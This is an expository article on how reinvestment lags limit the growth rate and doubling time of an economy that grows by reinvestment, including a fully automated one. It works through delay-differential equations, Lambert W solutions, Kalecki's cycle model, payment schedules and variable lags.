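# Reinvestment Lags and the Limits They Put on Economic Doubling Times

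## Growth by reinvestment, and where the lag enters

A reinvestment lag is the time between committing output to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Capital here means anything people make to produce other things, such as factories, machine tools, power stations and robots. When an economy grows by putting part of its output back into capital, the lag slows growth, because the capital that starts producing this year came from the smaller output of an earlier year. Economists have written about such lags since the nineteenth century, mostly as a cause of booms and slumps. The lags also bear on the newer question of how fast output could double in an economy where machines do all the work, including building more machines.

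### Machines that make machines

Suppose an economy has 1,000 identical machines that can build copies of themselves as well as other goods. Each machine produces goods worth half a machine every year, so annual output per unit of capital, A, is 0.5. The owners consume 60% of the output and reinvest the other 40%, so the saving rate, s, is 0.4. Each working machine therefore pays for sA = 0.2 new machines a year. This product is the zero-lag growth rate, a, at which the stock would grow if new machines started work as soon as the owners paid for them and no machine wore out.

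If 5% of the machines wear out each year (a depreciation rate, δ, of 0.05), the stock grows at a − δ = 0.15, or 15% a year. This is a continuous growth rate, g, so after t years the stock is e^(gt) times its original size. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g, which is 4.6 years here. It doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so a million machines would also take 4.6 years to become two million.

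Economists call this the AK model, after its production equation Y = AK, where Y is yearly output and K is capital. It has two assumptions, which *Microeconomic Structure determines Macroeconomic Dynamics. Aoki defeats the Representative Agent* (2014) lays out: output is proportional to capital, and capital changes by the difference between saving and depreciation. Put together, they give

dK/dt = sAK − δK.

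The K in this equation combines physical, human and intellectual capital into one number. An objection in the same work is that real capital consists of unlike parts that grow at different rates and contribute to one another's growth. The objection is fair, and it becomes important once industries have different lags, but one number is enough for a first look at what a lag does.

### Why automation makes the model relevant

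The AK model describes present economies poorly because machines need people to run them, and people can't be manufactured. Output is commonly written as Y = Z·L^0.7·M^0.3, where L is the number of workers, M is the stock of machines and buildings, and Z is a fixed level of technology. If M doubles while L stays constant, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%, and output per machine falls by 38%. Each further doubling of M cuts output per machine by another 38%, until the machines produce barely enough to replace themselves. These diminishing returns end growth by reinvestment alone.

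With full automation, the workforce would no longer be fixed. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) keep the production equation above but make labour "accumulable", so that investment can build workers as well as machines. Suppose an artificial worker costs c to build, and let K stand for the whole capital stock, including artificial workers, so that K = M + cL. If workers and machines wear out at the same rate, output is highest when workers make up 70% of the value of K and machines 30%. With that split, L and M both grow in proportion to K, and since the exponents 0.7 and 0.3 add up to one, output does too. The result is Y = AK, with A = Z·0.7^0.7·0.3^0.3 / c^0.7, so making workers cheaper to build raises A and speeds up growth.

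Using US figures, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would pass 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if the cost per worker, c, were below $150,000 times s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They put c at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% would be enough, which is ordinary by Western standards. But the result is sensitive to c. At $100,000 per worker, the required saving rate is about 75%. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, and the paper lists as an open question whether robots capable of most physical work would cost about as much as their computers or far more.

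At 30% annual growth, output doubles in under three years, while building a factory can easily take two, so it matters a good deal whether the calculation allows for the lag. Erdil and Besiroglu consider investment delays and report only a minor reduction in growth. But they model realised investment as an exponential moving average of past spending, which lets some of the money become productive almost at once. A factory that produces nothing until it is complete would constrain growth more.

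### The equation with a lag

Suppose, then, that every new machine starts work exactly T years after someone pays for it. This is a fixed lag, the same for every unit invested. Let K(t) count only working capital, meaning capital that is actually producing (accountants use the phrase for something else). The growth equation becomes

dK/dt = sA·K(t−T) − δK(t).

The first term on the right is the flow of machines starting work today. The output of T years ago paid for them, and the machines working then, K(t−T), produced that output. The second term is wear on the machines working now. The pipeline is capital that has been paid for but does not yet produce.

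Published models often define capital differently. In *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues (2025) count as capital everything that has been paid for, including what is still in the pipeline. Today's output then depends on the capital of T years ago, as does depreciation, since only capital in use wears out. The two conventions give the same growth rate when depreciation is zero and slightly different rates otherwise, but the choice between them affects cycles more than growth.

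An equation in which the present rate of change depends on the state at an earlier time is called a delay-differential equation. Without a lag, the current number of machines is enough to determine future growth, but with a lag, we also need to know how that number changed over the preceding lag period. With T = 2 years, close to the average time to install a facility that Fabbri and colleagues quote from data on American companies, two economies that each have 1,000 working machines today can grow at different rates. In the first, the stock has stood at 1,000 for the past two years. In the second, it has climbed steadily from 700. Machines now start work at a rate of 200 a year in the first economy but only 140 in the second, because those were funded by the output of the 700 machines working two years ago. After subtracting wear, the first stock is growing by 150 machines a year and the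 second by 90. Two years from now they will stand at about 1,286 and 1,229.

The pipeline holds 400 machines in one economy and 340 in the other. The timing of each machine's completion matters as well as the total, so the starting point has to be the whole path of K over the past T years. From that path one can calculate the next T years, then use those as the history for the following T years, and so on. Ferrara, Guerrini and Mavilia (2013), in *Modified Neoclassical Growth Models with Delay*, specify an initial function where an ordinary model has an initial value. Fabbri and colleagues describe the state of the economy at any moment by its current output and the record of what is on its way.

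This extra memory makes oscillation possible. Without a lag, the current capital stock alone determines whether the stock rises or falls. It can't oscillate, because to return to an earlier value it would have to rise from that value once and fall from it another time. With a lag, the direction also depends on how much investment is still in the pipeline, so the same stock can rise or fall. A burst of investment now brings a burst of new machines T years later, which raises output and leads to another burst of investment. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proved that an AK economy with a lag has a single path of steady growth and oscillates as it approaches that path.

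### Kalecki's lag

Economists knew that capital takes time to become productive before they had an equation for the delay. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons borrowed the example of a vineyard that bears nothing useful for at least three years, along with gold mines where the wait could reach five or six. The equation came from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. His 1933 paper in Polish, which appears in English in Kalecki (1971), *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy*, sets out the scheme step by step. Kalecki (1935), *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*, brought the equation to English-speaking readers.

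Kalecki separates investment into orders, production and deliveries. He assumes that every project takes the same construction time, though he admits that this is really an average, so the curve of deliveries is the curve of orders shifted later by that time. Production in any year equals total unfinished orders divided by the construction time, and roughly matches the orders placed half a construction period earlier. Firms order more when investment activity, and with it profit, is high, and less when they already own a lot of equipment.

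A cycle follows. Orders rise above what replacement requires, equipment makers get busy, profits go up and firms order still more. Deliveries exceed replacement, and the stock of equipment begins to grow, only after the construction time has passed. The growing stock then discourages new orders. Orders fall, but equipment ordered in the good years keeps arriving during the recession and deepens it. Eventually deliveries drop below replacement, the stock shrinks and orders pick up again. Kalecki had in mind cycles of 8 to 12 years.

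Kalecki built his model for an economy without a trend, one that returns to its original state after each cycle, so it has no growth rate for the lag to affect. Later authors added growth in various ways, and not all of them made it depend on the lag. In *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE*, Guerrini, Krawiec and Szydłowski (2020) use a model derived from Kalecki's that has an exponential trend, and they spread the lag out so that different units of investment take different times. They set the growth rate themselves, so the lag helps determine whether the economy cycles around its trend but doesn't affect how steep the trend is.

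### Diminishing returns: the lag changes the level

The same limitation applies, for a different reason, to most work on lags and growth, which uses Robert Solow and Trevor Swan's 1956 model. In that model, people save a fixed share of output, as in the AK model, but capital has diminishing returns and the workforce grows at a rate n set outside the model. As capital per worker rises, output per unit of capital falls, until saving is just enough to replace worn-out capital and equip new workers. From then on, capital and output grow at n. The saving rate affects how rich the economy becomes but not this final growth rate. Before adding a lag, *The discrete Solow model with time-to-build* (Matsumoto, Molnár and Szidarovszky, 2025) restates the result that, without technical progress, long-run growth equals labour-force growth wherever the economy starts.

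Adding a lag leaves that rate at n as long as the economy settles down. Ferrara and colleagues find that the steady level of capital also stays the same if the population is constant. *On the convergence and the steady state in a delayed Solow model*, by Varszegi, finds that the level changes when the population grows. With a growing workforce, today's workers use capital that a smaller workforce paid for, so each has a little less of it. If wear applies at once to all existing capital, Varszegi's formula shows that a lag of T years multiplies the steady level of capital per worker by e^(−αnT/(1−α)), where α is the exponent on capital. For α = 1/3, a workforce growing at 2% a year and a lag of two years, the loss is about 2%. The loss disappears when n is zero, which matches the result from Ferrara and colleagues.

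Most of this literature concerns cycles, and whether they arise depends on how depreciation is modelled. Ferrara and colleagues apply the same lag to depreciation as to production. An economy with too much capital then adjusts to the excess it had T years ago, and overshoots if the lag is long enough. They derive the critical lag at which lasting cycles appear. With α = 1/3 and 10% depreciation, it is nearly 24 years, far longer than almost anything takes to build. Varszegi shows that if depreciation acts immediately, the immediate correction always outweighs the lagged feedback, so no such cycles arise at any lag. Matsumoto and colleagues agree that a production lag alone does not destabilise the economy but a lag in depreciation can, and they find cycles when the lag is long and the labour force grows slowly or shrinks. Zak had studied such cycles in 1999. Guerrini reported them in 2012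 for a shrinking population, a finding that Varszegi disputes when depreciation is immediate. The cycles seem to have little practical importance at realistic lags. In Varszegi's examples, with lags of up to a year, the main effect is that the economy approaches its steady state 1 to 2% more slowly.

### Constant returns: the lag changes the growth rate

The lag has a much larger effect in the AK model than in the Solow model, although the mechanism is the same. If the economy grows at rate g, the output that paid for today's new capital was smaller than today's output by a factor of e^(−gT). The Solow model has the same factor with n in place of g, but n is given, so capital per worker falls slightly until investment is just enough to maintain it. In the AK model, output per unit of capital is the same however much capital there is, so the growth rate falls instead. In the machine example,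 a two-year lag lowers growth from 15% to about 11% a year, as the next section derives, and raises the doubling time from 4.6 to 6.3 years. Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi (2009), in *Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects in the time-to-build AK model*, examine how the lag is linked to what they call the "maximum capital reproduction rate".

Any claim that reinvestment lags limit long-run growth therefore depends on constant returns to everything the economy can build. This means that doubling all capital, including artificial workers, doubles output, so A stays constant as K grows. If some essential work remains human, labor is again a fixed input and the Solow results apply. If research also raises A as the economy expands, returns are increasing and growth accelerates, a case that needs separate treatment.

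Constant returns also depend on land and energy, which factories cannot make without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu put the physical limits on both at least some orders of magnitude above present use, but exponential growth uses up that room quickly. A hundredfold expansion takes fewer than seven doublings, or about 42 years at the example's 6.3-year doubling time. Constant returns can therefore be a fair assumption for a few decades of fast growth but a bad one for a century.

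## The growth rate with one fixed lag

With constant returns and a fixed lag, long-run growth depends only on the zero-lag growth rate a, the lag T and the depreciation rate δ. A small simulation shows the resulting rate, which can't be read directly from the growth equation, dK/dt = aK(t−T) − δK(t). The simulated economy starts with 1,000 working machines, and the output of each funds one new machine a year, so a = 1. The lag is one year, nothing wears out, and the pipeline starts empty.

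In the first year no new machines start work, because nobody paid for any the year before. In the second year the 1,000 machines funded during the first year arrive, and the stock reaches 2,000. Over the next four years it climbs to 3,500, 6,167, 10,875 and 19,175. The stock multiplies by 2 in the second year, 1.75 in the third, 1.762 in the fourth, and about 1.763 in each year after that. Without a lag, it would have multiplied by 2.718 every year.

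### The characteristic equation

Since the economy settles into steady growth, we can look for the steady rate without running the simulation. Suppose the stock is K(t) = e^(gt), where g is the unknown rate. (The starting size multiplies every term equally, so it cancels.) The stock then grows by g·e^(gt) a year, and its size T years ago was e^(g(t−T)), which is e^(gt)·e^(−gT). Putting both into the growth equation gives

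g·e^(gt) = a·e^(gt)·e^(−gT) − δ·e^(gt),

and dividing through by e^(gt) leaves

g + δ = a·e^(−gT).

Mathematicians call this the characteristic equation. The left side is the flow of new machines, per working machine, that the economy needs to offset wear and grow at rate g. The right side is the flow it gets, which is reduced by the factor e^(−gT) because it comes from output invested a time T earlier, when output was smaller.

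As g rises from zero, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet at one positive rate if a is greater than δ, meaning that machines produce more than enough to replace their own wear. In that case, a lag of any length can slow growth but can't turn it into decline.

In the previous section's machine economy, a = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and T = 2 years. Trying g = 0.11 gives 0.16 on the left side of the equation and 0.1605 on the right. The solution is g = 0.1104, or about 11% a year.

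Fabbri and colleagues, who count the pipeline as capital, get a slightly different equation, which in the notation used here is g = (a − δ)·e^(−gT). It gives a growth rate of 11.8% for the machine economy. They interpret the positive root as the "maximal attainable growth rate" because their version uses the full output per unit of capital, A, where this one uses a = sA.

### Solving for g

The unknown g appears both by itself and inside an exponential, so ordinary algebra can't isolate it. With δ = 0, multiplying both sides by T·e^(gT) gives

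gT·e^(gT) = aT.

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form: W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. For example, W(1) is about 0.567, because 0.567 × e^0.567 = 1. Here w is gT and x is aT, so

g = W(aT)/T.

In the simulation aT was 1, so g is 0.567 and the yearly multiple is e^0.567, or 1.763. With depreciation at rate δ, the same steps give g = W(aT·e^(δT))/T − δ.

In *On the Lambert W Function*, Corless, Gonnet and colleagues (1996) proposed naming the function after Johann Heinrich Lambert, who solved a related equation in 1758. They suggest that delay equations may be its most important use. W has two real values for some negative x but only one for positive x, so the economy has a single growth rate here too. Many mathematical packages include the function, and Newton's method finds its value in a few steps on a pocket calculator.

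The solution depends on a and T mostly through their product, aT, which is the number of new machines that one working machine pays for during one lag. A factory that pays for itself in a year and takes a year to build has aT = 1, and so does one that pays for itself in a month and takes a month to build. The second economy grows twelve times as fast, but gT is 0.567 in both.

### Short lags and long lags

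Rearranging the characteristic equation with δ = 0 gives g/a = e^(−gT), the growth rate as a fraction of the zero-lag rate. If the economy doubles n times during one lag, this fraction is 1/2ⁿ. A lag of a tenth of the doubling time therefore lowers the growth rate by about 7%, a lag of half the doubling time lowers it by 29%, and a lag equal to the doubling time halves it. The doubling time here is the actual one, which includes the effect of the lag.

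When aT is small, g is close to a. Corless and colleagues give a power series for W that begins x − x² + (3/2)x³, so with the first correction, g ≈ a(1 − aT). With a = 0.2 and a lag of six months, this gives 18% a year, compared with the exact rate of 18.3%. The series converges only while aT is below 1/e, about 0.37, so it can't be used for very fast growth.

When aT is large, W(aT) is roughly ln(aT) − ln ln(aT), so a affects growth only through its logarithm. Multiplying a by ten then adds a roughly constant amount to g, at most ln 10 / T, rather than multiplying g by ten. The table shows this for a one-year lag and no depreciation.

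| a (per year) | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Doubling time with no lag | ln(1 + a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.22 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.40 years | 25 days | 2.40 |
| 100 | 3.39 | 0.20 years | 2.5 days | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 0.13 years | 6 hours | 6.91 |

A thousandfold increase in a, from the top row to the bottom, raises growth only about ninefold, whereas with no lag growth would also have risen a thousandfold. The doubling time still falls with each row, and in the last three rows it is shorter than the lag.

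The last column is a simple upper limit that doesn't require W. For any lag,

g ≤ ln(1 + aT)/T.

To prove the limit for δ = 0, let w = gT, so that w·e^w = aT. For any number w, e^(−w) is at least 1 − w, because the curve e^(−w) never goes below its tangent line at w = 0. Multiplying by e^w and rearranging gives e^w ≤ 1 + w·e^w = 1 + aT. So w ≤ ln(1 + aT), and dividing by T gives the limit. Depreciation only lowers g, so the limit also holds with depreciation. Without depreciation, the limit overstates the growth rate by less than 40% at any value of aT. Hoorfar and Hassani (2008) derive other inequalities for W in *Inequalities on the Lambert W Function and Hyperpower Function*.

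The limit is also the growth rate of an imaginary economy in which time is divided into rounds of length T, and all the machines funded during a round start work together when it ends. Each machine's output funds aT others per round, so the stock multiplies by 1 + aT every T years, which is a growth rate of ln(1 + aT)/T. Machines funded later in a round have a shorter wait, and the average wait is T/2, so this economy grows faster than one in which every machine takes the full T.

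Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses the equation without depreciation in his 2026 series on the AI industrial explosion, as a toy model of a single-sector economy that reinvests all its output. He draws the same distinction between the two regimes by comparing the lag with the doubling time. In his fuller calculations with many industries, doubling times of about a year belong to the short-lag regime. The faster growth rates he finds when production methods are adapted to cheap automated labour move towards the long-lag regime.

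This comparison shows which input must be accurate for a growth estimate to be reliable. In the short-lag regime, an error in a passes almost fully into g, while an error in T has little effect. In a forecast of very fast growth, overestimating machine productivity changes the result little, but a lag that is wrong by half changes it a great deal.

### Productivity or speed

We can measure the two effects exactly. With δ = 0, taking logarithms of g = a·e^(−gT) gives

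ln g = ln a − gT.

For small changes, write dg/g for the proportional change in g, and likewise for a and T. Since gT changes when either g or T does,

dg/g = da/a − gT·(dg/g + dT/T).

Collecting the terms in dg/g gives

dg/g = [1/(1 + gT)]·da/a − [gT/(1 + gT)]·dT/T.

So a 1% rise in a raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + gT)%, and a 1% cut in T raises it by gT/(1 + gT)%. The two effects add up to 1%, so if machines pay for themselves 1% faster and take 1% less time to arrive, the economy's growth rate rises by 1%.

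Once gT exceeds 1, a 1% cut in the lag therefore raises growth more than a 1% gain in a. This happens when aT exceeds e, about 2.7, or equivalently when the doubling time is less than about 69% of the lag. The crossover falls between the first and second rows of the table. At a = 1, a 1% gain in a raises the growth rate by 0.64%, and a 1% cut in the lag raises it by 0.36%. At a = 100, the figures are 0.23% and 0.77%.

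Large changes follow the same pattern. At a = 100 and T = 1 year, doubling a raises the growth rate from 3.39 to 3.93, while halving the lag raises it to 5.72. In the machine economy, at the other end of the range, doubling the zero-lag growth rate from 0.2 to 0.4, for example by raising the saving rate from 40% to 80%, raises growth from 11% to 21%. Halving the two-year lag raises it only to 12.6%.

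Depreciation changes the size of both effects but not the crossover. In the machine economy, a 1% rise in a raises the growth rate by 1.1%, more than one for one, because depreciation takes 5% of the stock whatever a is. A 1% cut in the lag raises the growth rate by 0.24%. The ratio of the second effect to the first is gT, as it is without depreciation, and here it is only 0.22.

These figures compare equal percentage changes, which may have very different costs. Cutting a two-year construction project to one year could take twice as many crews and much more expensive equipment, which would lower a. The derivation treats a and T as independent, so it can rank small improvements but can't identify the cheapest.

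### In what sense the lag is a ceiling

For given values of a and T, long-run growth can't exceed W(aT)/T. This limit falls if anything wears out, and it doesn't rise just because the economy gets bigger. Since a = sA and an economy that funds its own growth can't reinvest more than it produces, a can't exceed A. In the machine economy A is 0.5, so even if its owners consumed nothing, a two-year lag would hold growth to about 25% a year, compared with 45% without the lag.

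This limit applies to the long-run rate, so an economy can exceed it for a while if its pipeline is full relative to its working stock. For example, the economy in the previous section that had held steady at 1,000 machines averages 12.6% a year over its next two years, although its long-run rate is 11%. A small automated sector can also grow faster than its own a and T allow by drawing on the savings of a much larger economy, until it becomes too large for the outside money to make much difference.

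The lag alone puts no ceiling on the growth rate, because a high enough value of a can produce any rate. With δ = 0, the required value is a = g·e^(gT), or g·2ⁿ for an economy that doubles n times per lag. With a one-year lag, doubling every six months requires a ≈ 5.5, meaning that a machine's output covers the cost of a replacement in about 66 days. Doubling every month requires a ≈ 34,000, or enough output to cover a replacement every 15 minutes. Such growth is extremely demanding but mathematically possible, so ruling out monthly doubling with a one-year lag also requires an upper limit on a.

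The limit on a could come from materials, energy, or the speed at which machines can work. In some processes, the limit is a fixed return per round. Suppose a crop takes T years to mature and each planted seed yields 1 + R seeds, whatever the farmer does. The stock of seed then multiplies by 1 + R every round, and as long as R stays fixed, its growth rate can't exceed ln(1 + R)/T. With R = 9 and one harvest a year, that limit is 2.3 a year, a tenfold annual increase. The earlier limit, ln(1 + aT)/T, has the same form, with aT in place of R, but it responds differently to a shorter lag. A crop that matured in half the time with the same yield would grow twice as fast. A factory that took half the time to build would still produce at the same rate once it was running, so it would produce only half as much during each lag, and growth wouldn't double.

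Building more projects at once doesn't lift these limits, because the equation already allows any number of projects to run in parallel. Construction starts immediately on every machine the economy can fund, and each machine arrives T years later, however many there are. No term slows construction when sites get crowded or crews run short. Only the economy's output limits how many projects can start. The machine economy, with its 1,000 machines, has enough output to start 200 new ones a year, and having room for 4,000 more wouldn't change that. If a real economy has too few sites or crews, adding them would bring its growth rate closer to W(aT)/T, but not above it.

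The derivation also assumes that owners pay the whole cost of a machine T years before it starts work. If they spread the spending over the build, the average dollar is spent closer to the date the machine starts work, so the reinvestment lag is shorter than the build time.

### Echoes of the early years

The characteristic equation also has infinitely many complex solutions of the form α + iω, where i is the square root of −1. They come in pairs, and each pair describes a wave in the capital stock that grows or shrinks at the rate α and has crests 2π/ω years apart. Corless and colleagues write the full solution of the equation without depreciation as a sum over all values of W, real and complex. The real value gives the trend, and the complex values give the waves around it. The economy's history before the starting date determines how strong each wave is.

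Every wave has a lower growth rate than the trend. For a complex root λ = α + iω, the characteristic equation is λ + δ = a·e^(−λT). Both sides must have the same size (modulus), and the size of the right side is a·e^(−αT). If α were at least g, the right side would have size at most a·e^(−gT), which equals g + δ. But the left side has a nonzero imaginary part, so its size would be greater than α + δ, and therefore greater than g + δ. The two sides could not then be equal, so α must be smaller than g. A wave may still grow in absolute terms, as the one with the largest α does when δ = 0 and aT is above about 4.7, but it always shrinks as a share of the stock.

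Bambi proved that an economy that chooses how much to consume oscillates as it converges. This result holds for a lag of any length, given an added assumption about how intensively the economy uses its capital.

The slowest-fading wave has crests somewhat more than one lag apart. With no depreciation and a one-year lag, the gap is 1.44 years at a = 1, 1.29 years at a = 10, and 1.15 years at a = 1,000. A burst of investment starts a second wave when the new machines begin to produce. Their output then pays for more machines year after year, so the second wave is broader than the first and peaks more than one lag after it.

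Echoes last much longer in very fast economies. At a = 1, each crest is only about 5% as large, relative to the trend, as the one before. At a = 10 the figure is about 26%, and at a = 1,000 it is about 68%. An economy with a large aT would therefore go through several visible rounds of boom and lull after a sudden start. In the machine economy, the crests are about three years apart, and each is less than 2% as large as the one before. The economy that began with a flat history grows at 12.6% for its first two years, then averages 10.9% over the next two and 11.0% over the two after that.

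The early years also permanently affect the size of the economy. The economy that had climbed from 700 machines to 1,000 also settles at 11% growth, but it stays about 4% smaller than the one that had held steady, for as long as both keep to the same equation. The gap can be calculated by counting each working machine as one and each machine in the pipeline as e^(−gu), where u is the number of years until it starts work. This gives about 1,359 for the economy with the flat history and 1,303 for the other. Fabbri and colleagues use the same weighting in what they call "equivalent capital", which adds the discounted output of everything in the pipeline to the output of the capital already at work.

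## Spending spread over the build, and lags that vary

In practice, owners usually pay builders as the work goes on, and some projects finish sooner than others. The fixed-lag equation allows for neither. Using the average lag in it gives a growth rate that is too high if payments are spread over the build, and too low if lags differ between machines. Both errors are small when the economy grows slowly and large when it grows fast.

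### Paying as the work goes on

Suppose every machine takes a build time of B years, and its owner pays for it in equal instalments over that time. Ignore wear for now. If the working stock K grows steadily at rate g, machines start work today at a rate of gK a year, and u years from now they will start at gK·e^(gu) a year. Every machine due within the next B years is under construction today, and each absorbs 1/B of its cost per year. Today's total spending is therefore

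(gK/B)·∫₀^B e^(gu) du = K·(e^(gB) − 1)/B.

The economy has aK to spend. Setting the two equal gives e^(gB) = 1 + aB, so

g = ln(1 + aB)/B.

This is the earlier upper limit, ln(1 + aT)/T, with B in place of T. When payment is spread evenly over the build, it is the actual growth rate, not just an upper limit.

The doubling time equals the build time exactly when aB = 1, as with a machine that copies itself one copy at a time. It finishes its first copy after B years, each machine then starts another, and there are four after 2B years. For the stock to double in less than one build time, each machine has to fund more than one copy at once.

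With wear, the equation becomes (g + δ)·(e^(gB) − 1)/(gB) = a. In the machine economy, where a = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, spreading the payments evenly over a two-year build gives growth of 12.6% a year, compared with 11.0% when owners pay everything at the start. A fixed lag of one year also gives 12.6%, which suggests that a fixed lag of half the build time can approximate evenly spread payments.

### Is the effective lag half the build time?

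With even payments, the average dollar is spent B/2 years before the machine starts work, so setting T = B/2 in the fixed-lag equation gives an approximate growth rate. The table compares this approximation with the exact result, assuming no wear. Growth rates are in units of 1/B, so for a one-year build they are rates per year.

| aB | All paid at the start | Shortcut: one payment halfway | Even payments (exact) |
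|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.65 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 3.39 | 5.72 | 4.62 |

The shortcut is very accurate at aB = 1 but overstates growth by almost a quarter at aB = 100. The single lag that gives the exact growth rate is 53% of the build time at aB = 1, 60% at aB = 10 and 67% at aB = 100. It keeps rising towards the whole build time as a increases.

The reason is that a machine needs all its instalments, and paying the early ones sacrifices more growth. A dollar spent on the first day of the build could have gone into other machines and grown by a factor of e^(gB), which equals 1 + aB, by the last day. The first dollar therefore costs the economy twice as much as the last when aB = 1, and 101 times as much when aB = 100. In the second case, the growth rate depends mainly on how much owners have to pay near the start.

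The same reasoning covers any payment schedule. If u is the time from a payment to completion, and E means the average over all the dollars in a project, then

g·E[e^(gu)] = a.

Moving any payment later reduces E[e^(gu)], so growth is faster for a given a. If all the payments come on the last day, u is zero and the lag disappears from the equation, however long the build takes.

### When owners actually pay

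The evidence doesn't particularly favour the convenient assumption that spending is spread evenly over the build. Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016), in *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth*, review estimates that disagree even about whether most of the money is spent early or late. For projects lasting four quarters, Altug estimated in 1989 that 70% of the spending falls in the first two, and rejected an even spread. Other researchers, including Del Boca and coauthors in a study of Italian firms, found that firms spend almost nothing while planning, then increasing amounts during construction. In some estimates, spending peaks in the middle or at both ends, and the pattern seems to differ between countries.

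Moderate differences in the spending schedule don't change the growth rate much. Suppose 70% of the cost is paid in the first half of the build and 30% in the second, evenly within each half. At aB = 1, growth is 0.66/B, compared with 0.69/B for even payments. Reversing the two shares gives 0.73/B. At aB = 100, the two schedules give 4.3/B and 5.0/B, still within 10% of the rate for even payments. The even-payment formula therefore seems good enough unless nearly all the money is spent at one end of the build.

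The timing of finance changes long-run growth only because returns to capital are constant. Fernández and Ruiz (2001), in *Time-to build, growth and welfare*, showed that in an AK economy, which has constant returns to capital, both growth and welfare depend on how a project's financing is spread over time. They then compared it with an economy that had the same long-run growth and interest rate, but whose growth rate was set outside the model. There, the same changes in financing had the opposite effect on welfare. Conclusions about project finance from models with a given growth rate therefore don't carry over to an economy that grows by reinvestment.

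Fernández and Ruiz note an exception in a footnote to the same paper. In an economy that accumulates both physical capital and human skills, lags in physical capital affect the growth rate only if physical capital helps to produce skills. If skilled people can train others without buildings or equipment, the reinvestment loop (the chain of production through which capital makes more capital) doesn't depend on physical capital, so construction delays lower output without changing its long-run growth rate. In a fully automated economy, this exception would matter only if something other than physical capital could drive growth, since machines can't make more machines without factories.

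### Lags that differ between machines

Now suppose that owners pay the whole cost in advance again, but the wait, τ, differs from one machine to the next, and nobody knows beforehand which will arrive early. The output of several past years then paid for the machines starting work today, so the single factor e^(−gT) in the fixed-lag equation becomes an average over machines:

g = a·E[e^(−gτ)].

Wear adds δ to the left side. When every machine has the same lag, this is the fixed-lag equation.

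Population biologists have long used the same rule under the name of the Euler–Lotka equation. It links a population's growth rate to the number of offspring individuals have at each age, and *Constructing stage-structured matrix population models from life tables* gives the standard form. If b(x) is the yearly number of offspring at age x, and l(x) is the share of individuals that survive to that age, then the growth rate g satisfies

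∫ e^(−gx)·b(x)·l(x) dx = 1.

This applies to machines if we count each one as born when its owner pays for it. With a fixed lag T and no wear, a machine has no offspring until age T and then produces them at a constant rate of a per year forever. The integral is (a/g)·e^(−gT), and setting it equal to one gives g = a·e^(−gT). The reinvestment lag therefore corresponds to the age at which an animal can first breed. If machines start work at different ages τ, b(x) is a times the share of machines at work by age x, and the equation becomes g = a·E[e^(−gτ)].

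### Why a fixed lag is the slowest

Variation in the lag speeds up growth. Suppose a = 10 and the average lag is one year, but half the machines take six months and the other half take eighteen. Growth is then 2.04 a year, compared with 1.75 if every machine took exactly one year. At a growth rate of 2, the economy grows by a factor of 2.7 in six months, so a machine that arrives six months early is worth 2.7 times as much as one that arrives on time. One that arrives six months late is worth 0.37 times as much, so the two together are worth about three machines that arrive on time.

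To prove the general result, let T be the average lag. For any positive g, the curve e^(−gτ) is convex, so it never goes below its tangent line at τ = T:

e^(−gτ) ≥ e^(−gT)·(1 − g(τ − T)).

Averaging both sides over machines gives E[e^(−gτ)] ≥ e^(−gT), because the average of τ − T is zero. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. At any given growth rate, varying lags therefore deliver at least as many new machines as a fixed lag with the same average, so the inflow matches what the economy needs at a higher growth rate. For a given average lag, growth is slowest when the lag doesn't vary.

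The same inequality appears in epidemiology, where the generation interval is the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that, for a given growth rate, assuming all intervals equal their mean gives the highest estimate of how many people each case infects. Similarly, a given rate of economic growth requires the highest value of *a* when the lag is fixed.

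Jensen's inequality has the opposite effect for instalments, so spreading them around the same average time slows growth. The curve e^(gu) is also convex, but the average in g·E[e^(gu)] = a measures what a machine costs, so a larger value means slower growth. A machine finished early can start producing while others are still under construction, but an early instalment on a machine produces nothing until that machine is finished.

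The difference becomes large when growth is fast. Three example economies show this, each with an average wait of B/2 years per dollar. In the first, owners pay for each machine evenly over B years. In the second, they pay once, B/2 years before completion. In the third, they also pay once, but the wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to B years. At aB = 1, the economies grow at 0.69/B, 0.70/B and 0.71/B respectively, rates too close for a forecaster to tell apart. At aB = 100, they grow at 4.6/B, 5.7/B and 10/B.

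For moderate variation, the average wait, T, and the standard deviation, σ, are enough to estimate the effect. The fixed-lag equation then needs a lag of about T − gσ²/2 when the wait varies between machines, and about T + gσ²/2 when the instalments for each machine have different waits. Even payments have σ² = B²/12, so at aB = 1 the second formula gives 0.529B, matching the exact value to three digits. Epidemiologists use the mean and variance in much the same way, as in *A practical generation interval based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics*, because they rarely know the full distribution of intervals.

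### Can late money make up for early money?

A model of spread-out investment can therefore follow either rule, depending on what it assumes about money spent late in a project. Bambi and colleagues use what they call "flexible" projects. Their economy divides each year's investment in fixed proportions among projects at every stage, and every dollar becomes a dollar of capital when its project ends, even if it was invested on the last day. Their maximum growth rate follows the equation for varying lags. They prove that shifting investment towards projects closer to completion can't lower this rate.

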